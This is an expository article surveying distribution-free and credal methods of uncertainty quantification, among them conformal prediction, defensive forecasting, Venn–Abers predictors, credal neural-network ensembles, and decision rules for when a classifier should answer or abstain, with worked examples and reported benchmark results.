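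None of these agents can say "I don't know", and adding an option to ask an expert would not be enough. Suppose the agent facing the two arms with changing chances could pay a small fee to learn which arm is better in the current round. In the worst case, the chances are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second arm is better anyway. Asking would then leave the agent with 0.4 minus the fee, whereas pulling the second arm without asking guarantees 0.4. A maximin agent would therefore refuse to ask, however small the fee, even though the first arm might have a 0.7 chance of paying out in that round.

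## Guarantees that assume no model of the data source

Methods that use an incomplete model still depend on someone thinking of a model that is true. Other methods use no hypotheses about the data source. Some assume only that the order of the cases carries no information, and others assume nothing at all. These methods limit the errors over a long run of forecasts but guarantee very little about any single forecast.

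### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the right answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that were not used in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the general procedure. Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on chest X-rays and set aside 99 labelled scans.

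1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the answer.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the 99 scans, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the cut-off, which is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted error rate. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
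4. For a new scan, report every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the system reports every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier rates a scan as 70% pneumonia, 25% normal and 5% COVID-19, the system reports "pneumonia or normal".

The proof of coverage assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases (the 99 and the new one) is equally probable. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable, and so are marbles drawn from a bag without being put back. Since the classifier never saw these 100 cases in training, the scores of their right answers are exchangeable too. The new scan's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. If it ranks among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100, it is at or below the cut-off and the right diagnosis is in the set.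 Ties between scores can only raise the probability that the set contains the right diagnosis.

This argument holds however good or bad the classifier is. A bad classifier gives high scores to right answers, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger. The argument does require enough calibration cases, at least 99 for a 1% error rate. With only 98, the cut-off would be the 99th smallest score, which does not exist, so the system has to list every answer.

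The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once the hospital has fixed its cut-off, the long-run coverage of its system will be somewhat above or below 90%. For independent cases without ties, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 999.

### Average coverage and coverage for each case

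A program could ignore the scan, list every possible diagnosis nine times in ten, and list none the rest of the time. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, so it would pass the same test as the conformal system. But that 90% is an average over full lists, which always contain the right diagnosis, and empty lists, which never do, so it isn't the chance that any particular list contains the right diagnosis. Similarly, if one patient in 100 has a rare disease, a system that never lists that disease can still have 99% coverage.

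A doctor would prefer a 90% guarantee for each patient, given everything in that patient's scan. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions. If the features vary continuously, so that no two cases are exactly alike, a method that keeps this guarantee for every possible data source must include each possible answer, right or wrong, with at least 90% probability in every case. This makes it no more informative than the program that ignores the scan.

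To see why, pick any scan x and any answer y, however absurd. Imagine a second data source that matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces scan x with y as the right answer. A sample of n cases from this source includes that pair with probability at most nε, so the method can rarely distinguish the two sources. Under the second source, the method must include y for scan x at least 90% of the time. It must therefore include y almost as often under the real source, and the possible shortfall shrinks to zero as ε does.

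A builder can still get a guarantee for groups that are fixed in advance, such as age bands, by computing a separate cut-off from the calibration cases in each group. Groups based on the right answer also work, and would stop the system from always missing the rare disease. More groups require more data. At a 10% error rate, each group needs at least nine calibration cases before its sets can leave anything out, so 99 scans are enough for at most 11 groups. Within each group, the guarantee still holds only on average.

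### Adjusting the error level after each miss

Exchangeability fails when the data source changes over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and correct the system as it goes. The system keeps a working error level αₜ, which it uses in place of α to find the cut-off. After each forecast it learns the right answer and updates

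αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches 10% on any sequence whatsoever, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing each set. The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the system lists every answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the system lists nothing, so it must miss and αₜ falls. The working level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change is γ times the sum of all the terms (α − errₜ), that sum can't grow without limit. After T rounds, the miss rate differs from α by at most

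(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With the numbers above and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 181/T. It guarantees a miss rate within about 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 rounds, but after 1,000 rounds the miss rate could still be as high as 28%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks, using a standard financial model refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They highlighted four stocks on which a fixed error level clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method's coverage fell far below 90% around the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, varied no more than it would if each forecast independently had a 10% chance of missing.

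A guarantee this general is weak. A forecaster can meet the long-run target without looking at any data, by alternating between ranges that include everything and ranges that include nothing, as Perdomo and Recht (2025) point out in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. The adaptive method can drift towards the same behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a close relative of it, which adjusts the cut-off directly, swings endlessly between almost certain misses and almost certain hits when the step size is constant, even if the data source never changes. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate stop the swings if the scores settle down, but they also make the system slower to react to a later change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is one attempt to speed up that reaction, and it evaluates methods by how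 soon coverage returns to the target after a shift.

### Defensive forecasting

Similar bookkeeping can produce probabilities. In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses each probability to offset its past errors, whatever the next outcome is. Perdomo and Recht explain it with a forecaster who only wants the average forecast to match the share of rainy days.

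Let the outcome y be 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, let p be the forecast, and let S be the sum of all the past errors y − p. After the next day, the square of the accumulated error is

S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The last term is at most 1, and the forecaster can keep the middle term from being positive. If S is above 0, it has forecast too little rain so far, and it chooses p = 1 so that y − p cannot be positive. Otherwise it chooses p = 0 so that y − p cannot be negative. S² therefore grows by at most 1 a day, so after T days the average forecast is within 1/√T of the share of rainy days.

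The table follows this rule when it rains every other day.

| Day | S before | Forecast | Outcome | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster repeats the previous day's weather as its forecast. Its average forecast and the share of rainy days are both one half, so it passes its test perfectly, even though it was certain and wrong on all four days.

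A stricter test gives better forecasts. Suppose the forecaster must also keep the sum of p × (y − p) small, which stops it from making confident forecasts of rain that keep failing. It now computes A, the sum of the past errors, and B, the sum of the past errors each multiplied by its forecast. It then looks for a p at which A + pB = 0. At that p the middle term vanishes, whatever the weather does. If A + pB has no such point between 0 and 1, the forecaster picks 1 when the expression is positive and 0 when it is negative. On the same alternating weather, starting from 0.5, the forecasts are

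0.5, 1, 0, 0.67, 0, 0.70, 0.08, 0.66, 0.20, 0.64, 0.25.

After day 3, for example, A is 0.5 and B is −0.75, so the next forecast is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The forecasts still don't follow the pattern, but the failures have made them less extreme. To predict the alternation, the forecaster would need a test that involves the previous day's weather.

With a richer family of tests, the same search yields approximately calibrated forecasts. The average weighted error after T rounds is at most √(2/T), or about 1.4% after 10,000 rounds, for any weighting that changes gradually with the forecast. This bound holds even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The idea resembles the betting market behind Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models.

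*Prediction in the Worst Case* (Foster, 1991) gives an early guarantee of this kind. Given any countable list of predictors, it constructs one whose mean squared error is at least as low as that of every predictor on the list, for every infinite data sequence. It also gives bounds for finite samples. In Perdomo and Recht's version for a finite list of N experts, the forecaster's mean squared error over T rounds exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(N)/(2T), even if none of the experts is right. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 0.0003.

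Perdomo and Recht stress that such forecasts are only as good as the tests and baselines chosen for them. The forecasts are also precise, so they do not show how much evidence supports them.

### Venn–Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Ivan Petej, 2012) introduced a method for yes-or-no questions that returns two probabilities for each new case instead of one. It uses the scores of an existing classifier and a set of calibration cases.

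1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label "no". Fit the best curve from scores to probabilities that never falls as the score rises, a technique called isotonic regression. Read off the probability of "yes" for the new case, p₀.
2. Repeat this with the label "yes" to get p₁.
3. Report the pair, p₀ and p₁.

The fitted curve is a staircase, and the probability on each step is the share of "yes" labels among the cases there. Suppose the new case lands on a step with nine calibration cases, three of them "yes", and does not move the step's boundaries. Then p₀ is 3/10 and p₁ is 4/10. With 300 "yes" labels among 999 cases, the pair would be 0.300 and 0.301. When the boundaries stay fixed, p₀ and p₁ are exactly the endpoints of the interval from Walley's model for counts with s = 1. The new case can also shift the boundaries, which can widen the gap between p₀ and p₁.

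One of the two fits uses the new case's true label. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability from that fit is perfectly calibrated, because the new case is equally likely to be any of the cases on its step. Its chance of being a "yes" is therefore the share of "yes" labels on that step.

A wide gap means a single label can noticeably change the estimate, usually because few calibration cases have similar scores. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) treats the pair as a lower and an upper probability, and a large gap as low confidence in the estimate. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to numerical outcomes and uses the width of the range to measure epistemic uncertainty, because the range widens when the calibration step overfits.

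The label that the user is trying to predict determines which of the two numbers is calibrated. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) therefore objects that the guarantee does not tell the user what to output. The paper reports a failed attempt to prove that the gap between the two numbers bounds the calibration error of a single reported number, and it gives a construction suggesting that no such general result is possible.

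A narrow gap can also mislead. If a classifier gives every patient the same score, and 499 of the 999 calibration patients are sick, the pair is 0.499 and 0.500 for everyone. The overall share of sick patients is well established, but the score carries no information about any particular patient. The gap measures how much calibration data supports the step from score to probability, not how informative the score is.

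### Conformal sets, credal sets and worst-case decisions

A conformal set lists answers without giving them probabilities, but recent work connects it to credal sets through the p-value of each candidate answer. With 99 calibration scans, the p-value is the share of the 100 scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. The conformal set at a 10% error rate contains the answers with p-values above 0.1.

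*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) uses these p-values to build a credal set. Suppose "normal" has a p-value of 1, pneumonia 0.4 and COVID-19 0.06. The credal set contains every distribution that gives COVID-19 at most 0.06, and pneumonia and COVID-19 together at most 0.4. The smallest set of answers with a lower probability of at least 0.9 is "normal or pneumonia", at 0.94. This is also the conformal set, and the paper proves that the two agree in general and have the same guarantee. The guarantee still holds only on average, so 0.06 is not a limit on this patient's chance of having COVID-19.

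The credal set contains more information than the list of answers. Pneumonia would be on the list whether its p-value was 0.11 or 0.9, but at 0.11 it would barely qualify. Chau et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, therefore measure uncertainty by the geometry of the credal set rather than the number of answers.

Other researchers begin with a credal set and derive the answers from it. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution of labels for the case at hand. If the set is valid, a list of answers with a lower probability of 90% has at least 90% coverage for that case, which conformal prediction alone cannot guarantee. Validity is a strong assumption, though weaker than knowing the true distribution. *CREDO* (2026) builds a credal set for each input, so that the range can widen where epistemic uncertainty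 is high. It then applies split conformal calibration, which preserves the average coverage guarantee even if the credal sets are wrong.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use conformal prediction sets to make decisions. The decision-maker wants a utility guaranteed with, say, 98% probability, and wants that guaranteed utility to be as high as possible on average. The paper proves that if the decision-maker knows only a prediction set with the right coverage, the best policy is maximin, which means choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility over the answers in the set. In the paper's medical example, if the set is "normal or pneumonia", the worst-case utilities are 0 for doing nothing, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests, so the best action is more tests. If the set were just "pneumonia",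 the best action would be antibiotics, with a utility of 10.

They also prove that, with well-designed sets, this rule does as well as the best policy that uses the full distribution. Such sets allow more misses where doing so raises the promised utility most. For example, if leaving out one unlikely diagnosis would greatly raise the promised utility for a patient, the method accepts a higher chance of a miss for that patient and a lower one for others. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds the sets from a classifier's estimated probabilities and then calibrates them, so the guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor.

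On a public collection of chest X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues compared Risk-Averse Calibration with a policy that maximises expected utility under calibrated probabilities. That policy had the highest average utility but selected no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration cut this share to below 10% at a 2% error rate, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, it recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%. Whether it is the better choice therefore depends on how much worse a rare disaster is than the utility table implies. The guarantee again holds on average over patients, and Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for particular groups, diagnoses or actions to future work.

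### When the data change

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner, and the classifier now gives right answers lower probabilities. The old cut-off no longer matches the new scores, so coverage might fall from 90% to 70%, possibly with no sign of it in the output. The sets may stay as small as before, because their size depends on the classifier's probabilities and the old cut-off. A Venn–Abers gap may also stay as narrow, because the curve is still fitted to the old calibration cases.

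The surest way to notice a drop in coverage is to keep obtaining the right answers for some cases and count the misses. If coverage is 90%, the probability of 20 or more misses in 100 independent cases is about 0.2%. But someone who repeats this check every day will eventually get a false alarm. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that can run forever. Each new case gets a p-value from comparing its score with all the earlier ones, and the system multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 2(1 − p). As long as the data are exchangeable, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, for the same reason that the true theory's posterior in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail rarely falls close to zero. Eight cases in a row with a p-value of 0.05 would raise the total to about 170 and set off the alarm.

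This simple version can be slow to detect a change that comes late, because the total usually shrinks on unchanged data, typically to far below one billionth after 100 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to more powerful versions. The score can also measure how unusual the input looks, and the test then needs no right answers. That test would detect the new scanner, but not a new disease strain that looks the same on a scan and needs a different diagnosis.

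The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès forces the miss rate back towards 10%, so counting misses is less informative and the user has to watch the prediction sets instead. If the sets grow until they contain nearly every answer, or alternate between containing every answer and containing none, the classifier is no longer useful even though its coverage is still on target. The method also needs feedback to adjust its working error level, so if the correct diagnoses arrive months late, that level stays the same for all the patients in between.

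## Getting probability intervals from a neural network

A hospital that learns the correct diagnoses months late can't count its system's misses in time, so each unreliable forecast needs to come with a warning. A standard neural network doesn't provide one. It turns an image into a list of numbers called features, uses them to compute a score for each class, and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It might give "cat" the same 70% for a blurred photograph of a cat and for an X-ray unlike anything in its training data. To get an interval, a builder needs more information about what the network has not learned.

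### The spread of an ensemble

Probability intervals most often come from disagreement between networks. The builder trains an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) call this a credal wrapper in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, and give the example of three weather forecasters. The first gives rain a probability of 0.2, sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2. The second gives rain 0.1, sun 0.2 and cloud 0.7, and the third gives rain 0.7, sun 0.1 and cloud 0.2. The average is about 0.33 for rain, 0.30 for sun and 0.37 for cloud, which hides that each forecaster favoured a different outcome. The wrapper reports 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. Its credal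 set contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within these intervals. Some of these distributions, such as 0.2 for rain, 0.1 for sun and 0.7 for cloud, are not weighted averages of the three forecasts.

If the system has to name one class, the wrapper moves the same fraction of the way up every interval, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the lower ends add up to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6, so the fraction is (1 − 0.4)/1.6 = 0.375, and cloud has the highest probability by a small margin, at 0.39.

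This method assumes that networks give different predictions where their predictions are unreliable. But the networks all learn from the same data, so if one learns to recognise tanks by the brightness of the photographs, the others may too. The interval also depends on the size of the ensemble. Adding a network can widen the interval but never narrow it, so 50 networks will give an interval at least as wide as any five of them would.

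One variant makes its ten networks differ by training them on different shares of each batch of data, from the worst-predicted half up to the whole batch. Credal deep ensembles combine networks that each learn a lower and an upper probability for every class. Builders can also use several fine-tuned copies of a language model as the ensemble.

### Sets of priors and nearly best models

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, starting from a prior. Credal Bayesian deep learning applies the generalised Bayes rule to such networks, using several priors and likelihoods (versions of the model). It assumes that at least one prior-likelihood pair is adequate and that the software can approximate each posterior well. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, note that this inference can be computationally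 demanding.

A builder can instead apply the likelihood cut-off α to whole networks, and keep those that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. Nobody can search all possible networks, so *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* trains ten from deliberately varied starting points and stops each one when it reaches a set threshold. A method that needs less computation shifts one trained network's scores until the fit becomes too poor. Both methods rely on the networks they find being representative of the rest. That is doubtful for inputs far from the training data, where a flexible network can give almost any answer and still fit every training image. The full set of well-fitting networks could then give almost vacuous intervals even when the ten trained networks agree.

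### Networks that output bounds

A network can also output the imprecise forecast directly. *CreINNs* (2024) describes one that produces a probability interval for each class. The random-set network in Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) assigns weight to sets of classes as well as single classes. Suppose it puts 0.5 on "cat", 0.1 on "dog", 0.3 on "cat or dog" and 0.1 on the set of all classes. The lower probability of a cat is 0.5, the weight on "cat" alone. The upper probability is 0.9, the total weight on "cat" and the sets that include it. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the builder gives the network a small selection, such as 20.

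These networks need only one training run, but ordinary training labels don't show how wide an interval should be, so the width comes from the training objective. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes another way to avoid running a whole ensemble, by training one network to imitate it. Caprio and colleagues put an interval around a single network's output and use a slower credal model to set the interval's width. Their guarantee limits how much the fast version understates risk on average, relative to the slower model, but does not correct errors in the slower model itself.

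### Counting similar training cases

These methods all derive their intervals from models or training objectives, and none of them checks whether the training data contained anything like the new input. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by Timo Löhr and co-authors, bases its intervals on that check and pairs them with a risk-averse decision rule. Its method, CreWare, works on an already trained network.

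1. Run every training image through the network and store its features and its label.
2. Compute the features of the new image and find the 200 stored images closest to it.
3. Give each of these a weight between 0 and 1 that falls quickly with distance. A training image at the typical distance between nearest neighbours gets a weight of about 0.19, and one twice as far away gets about 0.0013.
4. Add up the weights for each class. The total e is the evidence, a kind of count of similar cases, and each class's share of it is the estimated probability p̂ of that class.
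5. Keep every distribution p that satisfies

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α)/e.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly p explains data that follow p̂. The right-hand side is the radius of the set. The formula applies the same relative-likelihood cut-off as before, but to the class probabilities for one image instead of to whole networks. The table uses α = 0.95, so log(1/α) is about 0.051.

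| New image | Evidence e | Radius | Interval for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and all similar images are cats | 10 | 0.005 | 0.995 to 1 |
| Familiar, with 70% of the weight on cats | 10 | 0.005 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Equivalent to one exact match, a cat | 1 | 0.051 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Unfamiliar, and the nearest images are cats | 0.01 | 5.1 | 0.006 to 1 |

An image whose seven nearest neighbours all lie at twice the typical distance has evidence of about 0.01. Its interval for "dog" runs from 0 to 0.994, although none of the neighbours is a dog. The second row has a narrow interval around a middling probability because the training data contain many similar images with mixed labels, so the width of CreWare's interval distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from a lack of similar images.

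With this setting, one matching case raises the lower probability to 0.95 (third row), whereas Walley's model with s = 2 would raise it only to one third. If e were an ordinary count of independent cases, an interval with α = 0.95 would contain the true share only about a quarter of the time in large samples, and a 95% confidence interval would require an α of about 0.15.

The evidence also depends on the quality of the features. If a network told tanks apart by brightness, CreWare would assign a lot of evidence to an American tank in sunshine being Soviet. Near-duplicates inflate the count too, since 50 frames from one video add nearly as much evidence as 50 separate photographs. Löhr and co-authors acknowledge the dependence on features and leave open whether the sets can have a formal guarantee.

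CreWare took about a tenth as long to train as the ensemble methods and less than a twentieth as long as credal Bayesian deep learning. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it stores 45,000 lists of 512 numbers, but replacing these with 1,000 representative points barely changed its ability to detect unfamiliar images.

### Turning a credal set into one number

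To rank inputs by ignorance, a system has to reduce each credal set to a single number, and researchers disagree about how. The three main candidates are these:

- The entropy gap. Entropy measures how random a distribution is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for a fair coin. The gap is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.
- The generalised Hartley measure. This converts the lower probabilities into weights on sets of classes, as in a random-set network, and adds up each weight times the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes in its set.
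- The diameter. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions in the set give to the same event.

| Credal set | Entropy gap | Hartley | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, probability 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two classes, probability 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two classes, probability 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two classes, vacuous | 1 | 1 | 1 |
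| Bag with 30 red marbles and 70 blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten classes, certainly a cat or a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten classes, vacuous | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |

The entropy gap falls from 0.52 to 0.03 when an interval moves to the middle without changing width, and it gives "0 to 0.5" the same value as "0 to 1", though the first is more informative. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* also argues that the gap is only the remainder from a subtraction and has no clear meaning. The Hartley measure avoids these faults, but computing it requires going through every set of classes, which is impossible for a thousand classes. The paper recommends the diameter, halved so that it never exceeds the paper's measure of total uncertainty. For an ensemble, computing the diameter only requires comparing pairs of members. However, it gives "a cat or a dog, no idea which" the same value as complete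 ignorance about ten classes.

In the paper's tests, a system refused the cases it was least sure of, and its score was its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all refusal rates. On 59 data sets with at most ten classes, the average score was 87.1% with the Hartley measure, 86.8% with the diameter and 79.5% with the entropy gap. The diameter took 0.004 seconds per data set, and the other two took about nine seconds each. But ranking cases by uncertainty due to chance, measured as how far even the most decisive distribution in the set falls short of certainty, scored 89.2%. A builder who only wants to skip likely mistakes may not need a measure of ignorance.

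### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Löhr and co-authors first tested whether the sets widen when accuracy falls. They trained a network on small images of blood cells, then added 11 types of corruption to the test images, each at five levels of severity. They measured set size as the average interval width across classes. As severity rose, accuracy dropped considerably, and CreWare's sets grew much more than those from the rival credal methods, which grew only slightly. The same happened with 15 types of corruption on CIFAR-10. Corruption is a good test because the right label is still known, so researchers can check whether wider sets go with more errors.

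They then measured how well the entropy gap separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, as the unfamiliar data, CreWare scored 0.931 and the best two of its six rivals scored 0.918. CreWare also led when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers (0.980 to 0.972) or places (0.941 to 0.920). Ranking by average interval width instead of the entropy gap lowered the CIFAR-100 scores to 0.926 for CreWare and 0.911 for the best rivals, so the gap worked better here despite its theoretical faults.

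The differences were far larger when blood cells were the familiar data. On breast scans, CreWare scored 0.983 and no rival scored above 0.1, so the rivals were more uncertain about the familiar blood cell than about the unfamiliar breast scan in at least nine pairs out of ten.

Y. L. Li and co-authors argued in 2025 that this kind of test is wrong for such models, because an ensemble's uncertainty is about which label is right, not whether the image comes from another source. Ten networks trained only on blood cells may all assign a breast scan to the same cell type, yet disagree about a genuine blood cell that lies between two types. A photograph from a new camera may be unfamiliar and still obviously show a cat. Löhr and co-authors cite this argument and reply that CreWare, unlike an ensemble, does compare the input with the training data. That explains why it scores best, but it also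 means that the test and the method measure the same thing. A high score shows that CreWare can detect unusual images, but not that its interval for "cat" has the right width.

All six rivals were credal methods, so the comparison leaves out simpler detectors that also use distances between features. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, DDU, in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. DDU measures how densely training images surround the new one. On unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10, it scored 0.899, against 0.872 for a single ordinary network. But on unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it scored only 0.681, against 0.777 for a single network. CreWare's published tests do not include ImageNet, so it could lose its advantage there too.

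### How much the ensemble contributes

An ensemble is more accurate than a single network even when it isn't treated as a credal set. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues helps separate the effect of ensembling from the effect of using a credal set, because its credal wrapper and its ordinary ensemble use the same trained networks. The first four rows of the table give AUROC scores for detecting unfamiliar images, and the last gives accuracy averaged over refusal rates.

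| Test | Single network | Ensemble as a distribution | Same ensemble as a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet, similar images | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet, very different images | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet, refusing uncertain cases | 0.927 | 0.935 | 0.930 |

Treating the ensemble as a set improved detection in every row, sometimes by more than the ensemble itself had. But it lost more than half of the ensemble's small gain in refusing uncertain cases.

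Even this comparison changes two things at once, since the two readings also use different measures of uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied three measures to each reading of the outputs of six kinds of network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the distribution scored 0.766 with mutual information, the usual measure of how much an ensemble disagrees, and 0.817 with a measure of how far the members lie from a central forecast. The set scored 0.780 with the entropy gap and 0.830 with the Hartley measure. Changing the measure moved the score by about 0.05, while the best set beat the best distribution by only 0.013. When the task was to refuse uncertain cases, the distance-based measure on the distribution ranked highest, but all six scores were within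 0.01 of each other on each data set.

This weakens the 2024 paper's case for the credal wrapper, because the paper compared the entropy gap of a set with the mutual information of a distribution. A builder who already has an ensemble can expect to gain more by trying a better uncertainty measure than by switching to a credal set. The set is still useful if the next step needs actual bounds, for instance to find the worst case for each possible action.

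### What the widths depend on

Several settings that control the widths of the intervals have little to do with evidence. For credal Bayesian deep learning, Löhr and co-authors used ten priors with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3, which they took from a software package because the original paper does not list any. They set α at 0.95 for the older relative-likelihood methods because earlier work found that value best for detecting unfamiliar images. CreWare has its own settings, including α, the number of neighbours and how quickly the weights fall with distance.

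A more direct test is whether the sets contain the true label probabilities. Hofman and colleagues approximated these by the votes of several people who had labelled the same image. On microscope images of mouse bone, the credal wrapper's intervals contained the full distribution of votes for only about 3% of images, and the other two methods they tested did little better. On a small set of MRI scans, the relative-likelihood ensemble's intervals contained the distribution for 83% of images, but they averaged about 0.67 in width. The credal wrapper's intervals contained it for 23% and averaged about 0.13 in width.

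The test is harsh. About 15 votes per bone image give only a rough estimate of the true probabilities. When all the voters agree, the other classes get a share of exactly zero. An ordinary network almost never outputs zero, so a strict test can count a nearly perfect forecast as a miss. Even so, with a success rate of 3%, a builder can't treat these intervals as bounds on the true probability without checking them on cases that several people have labeled.

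## Deciding whether to answer, offer several answers or abstain

To decide whether to answer, a system needs a decision rule as well as probability intervals. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the system puts the probability of A between 0.55 and 0.75, of B between 0.20 and 0.35, and of C between 0.05 and 0.15. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, and abstaining earns 0. Depending on the decision rule, the system should answer A, abstain, or treat both as acceptable.

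### The threshold for a single probability

For a precise forecaster the choice is simple. If p is the probability that an answer is right and κ is the penalty for a wrong one, the expected score from answering is

p − κ(1 − p) = (1 + κ)p − κ.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses κ points and abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p that the answer is correct is greater than κ/(1 + κ). With a penalty of 1.5, the threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A forecaster that gives A a probability of 0.65 has an expected score of 0.125 points from answering A, so it answers.

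This is a version of Chow's 1970 reject rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for a classifier that loses 1 for a mistake and c for declining to answer. The classifier should answer only if p is above 1 − c. In the example, declining to answer is 1 point worse than a right answer, and a mistake is 2.5 points worse. Rescaling so that a mistake loses 1 gives c = 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the threshold is again 0.6.

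The paper also points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The width of an interval therefore matters only if the interval contains the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a system can safely act on the wide interval from 0.65 to 0.95, while the narrow one from 0.58 to 0.62 leaves the decision open.

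*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target t in their instructions. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers makes t the right threshold for answering. This penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

### Four rules for a credal set

When the probabilities are intervals, so are the expected scores.

| Option | Lowest expected score | Highest expected score |
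|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Answer B | −1 | −0.625 |
| Answer C | −1.375 | −1.125 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

*Interval dominance* picks A, because A's lower probability of 0.55 exceeds the upper probabilities of B and C. A is therefore the best of the three answers, but it may not be worth giving. To decide whether it is, the builder has to add abstaining, which scores zero, as a fourth option and compare expected scores. This rules out B and C but leaves both A and abstaining, because A's expected score could be above or below zero.

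Under the *maximin rule*, the system abstains, because the expected score for answering A could be as low as −0.125. For a single answer, this rule is equivalent to applying Chow's threshold to the lower probability, which is 0.55 here and falls below the threshold of 0.6.

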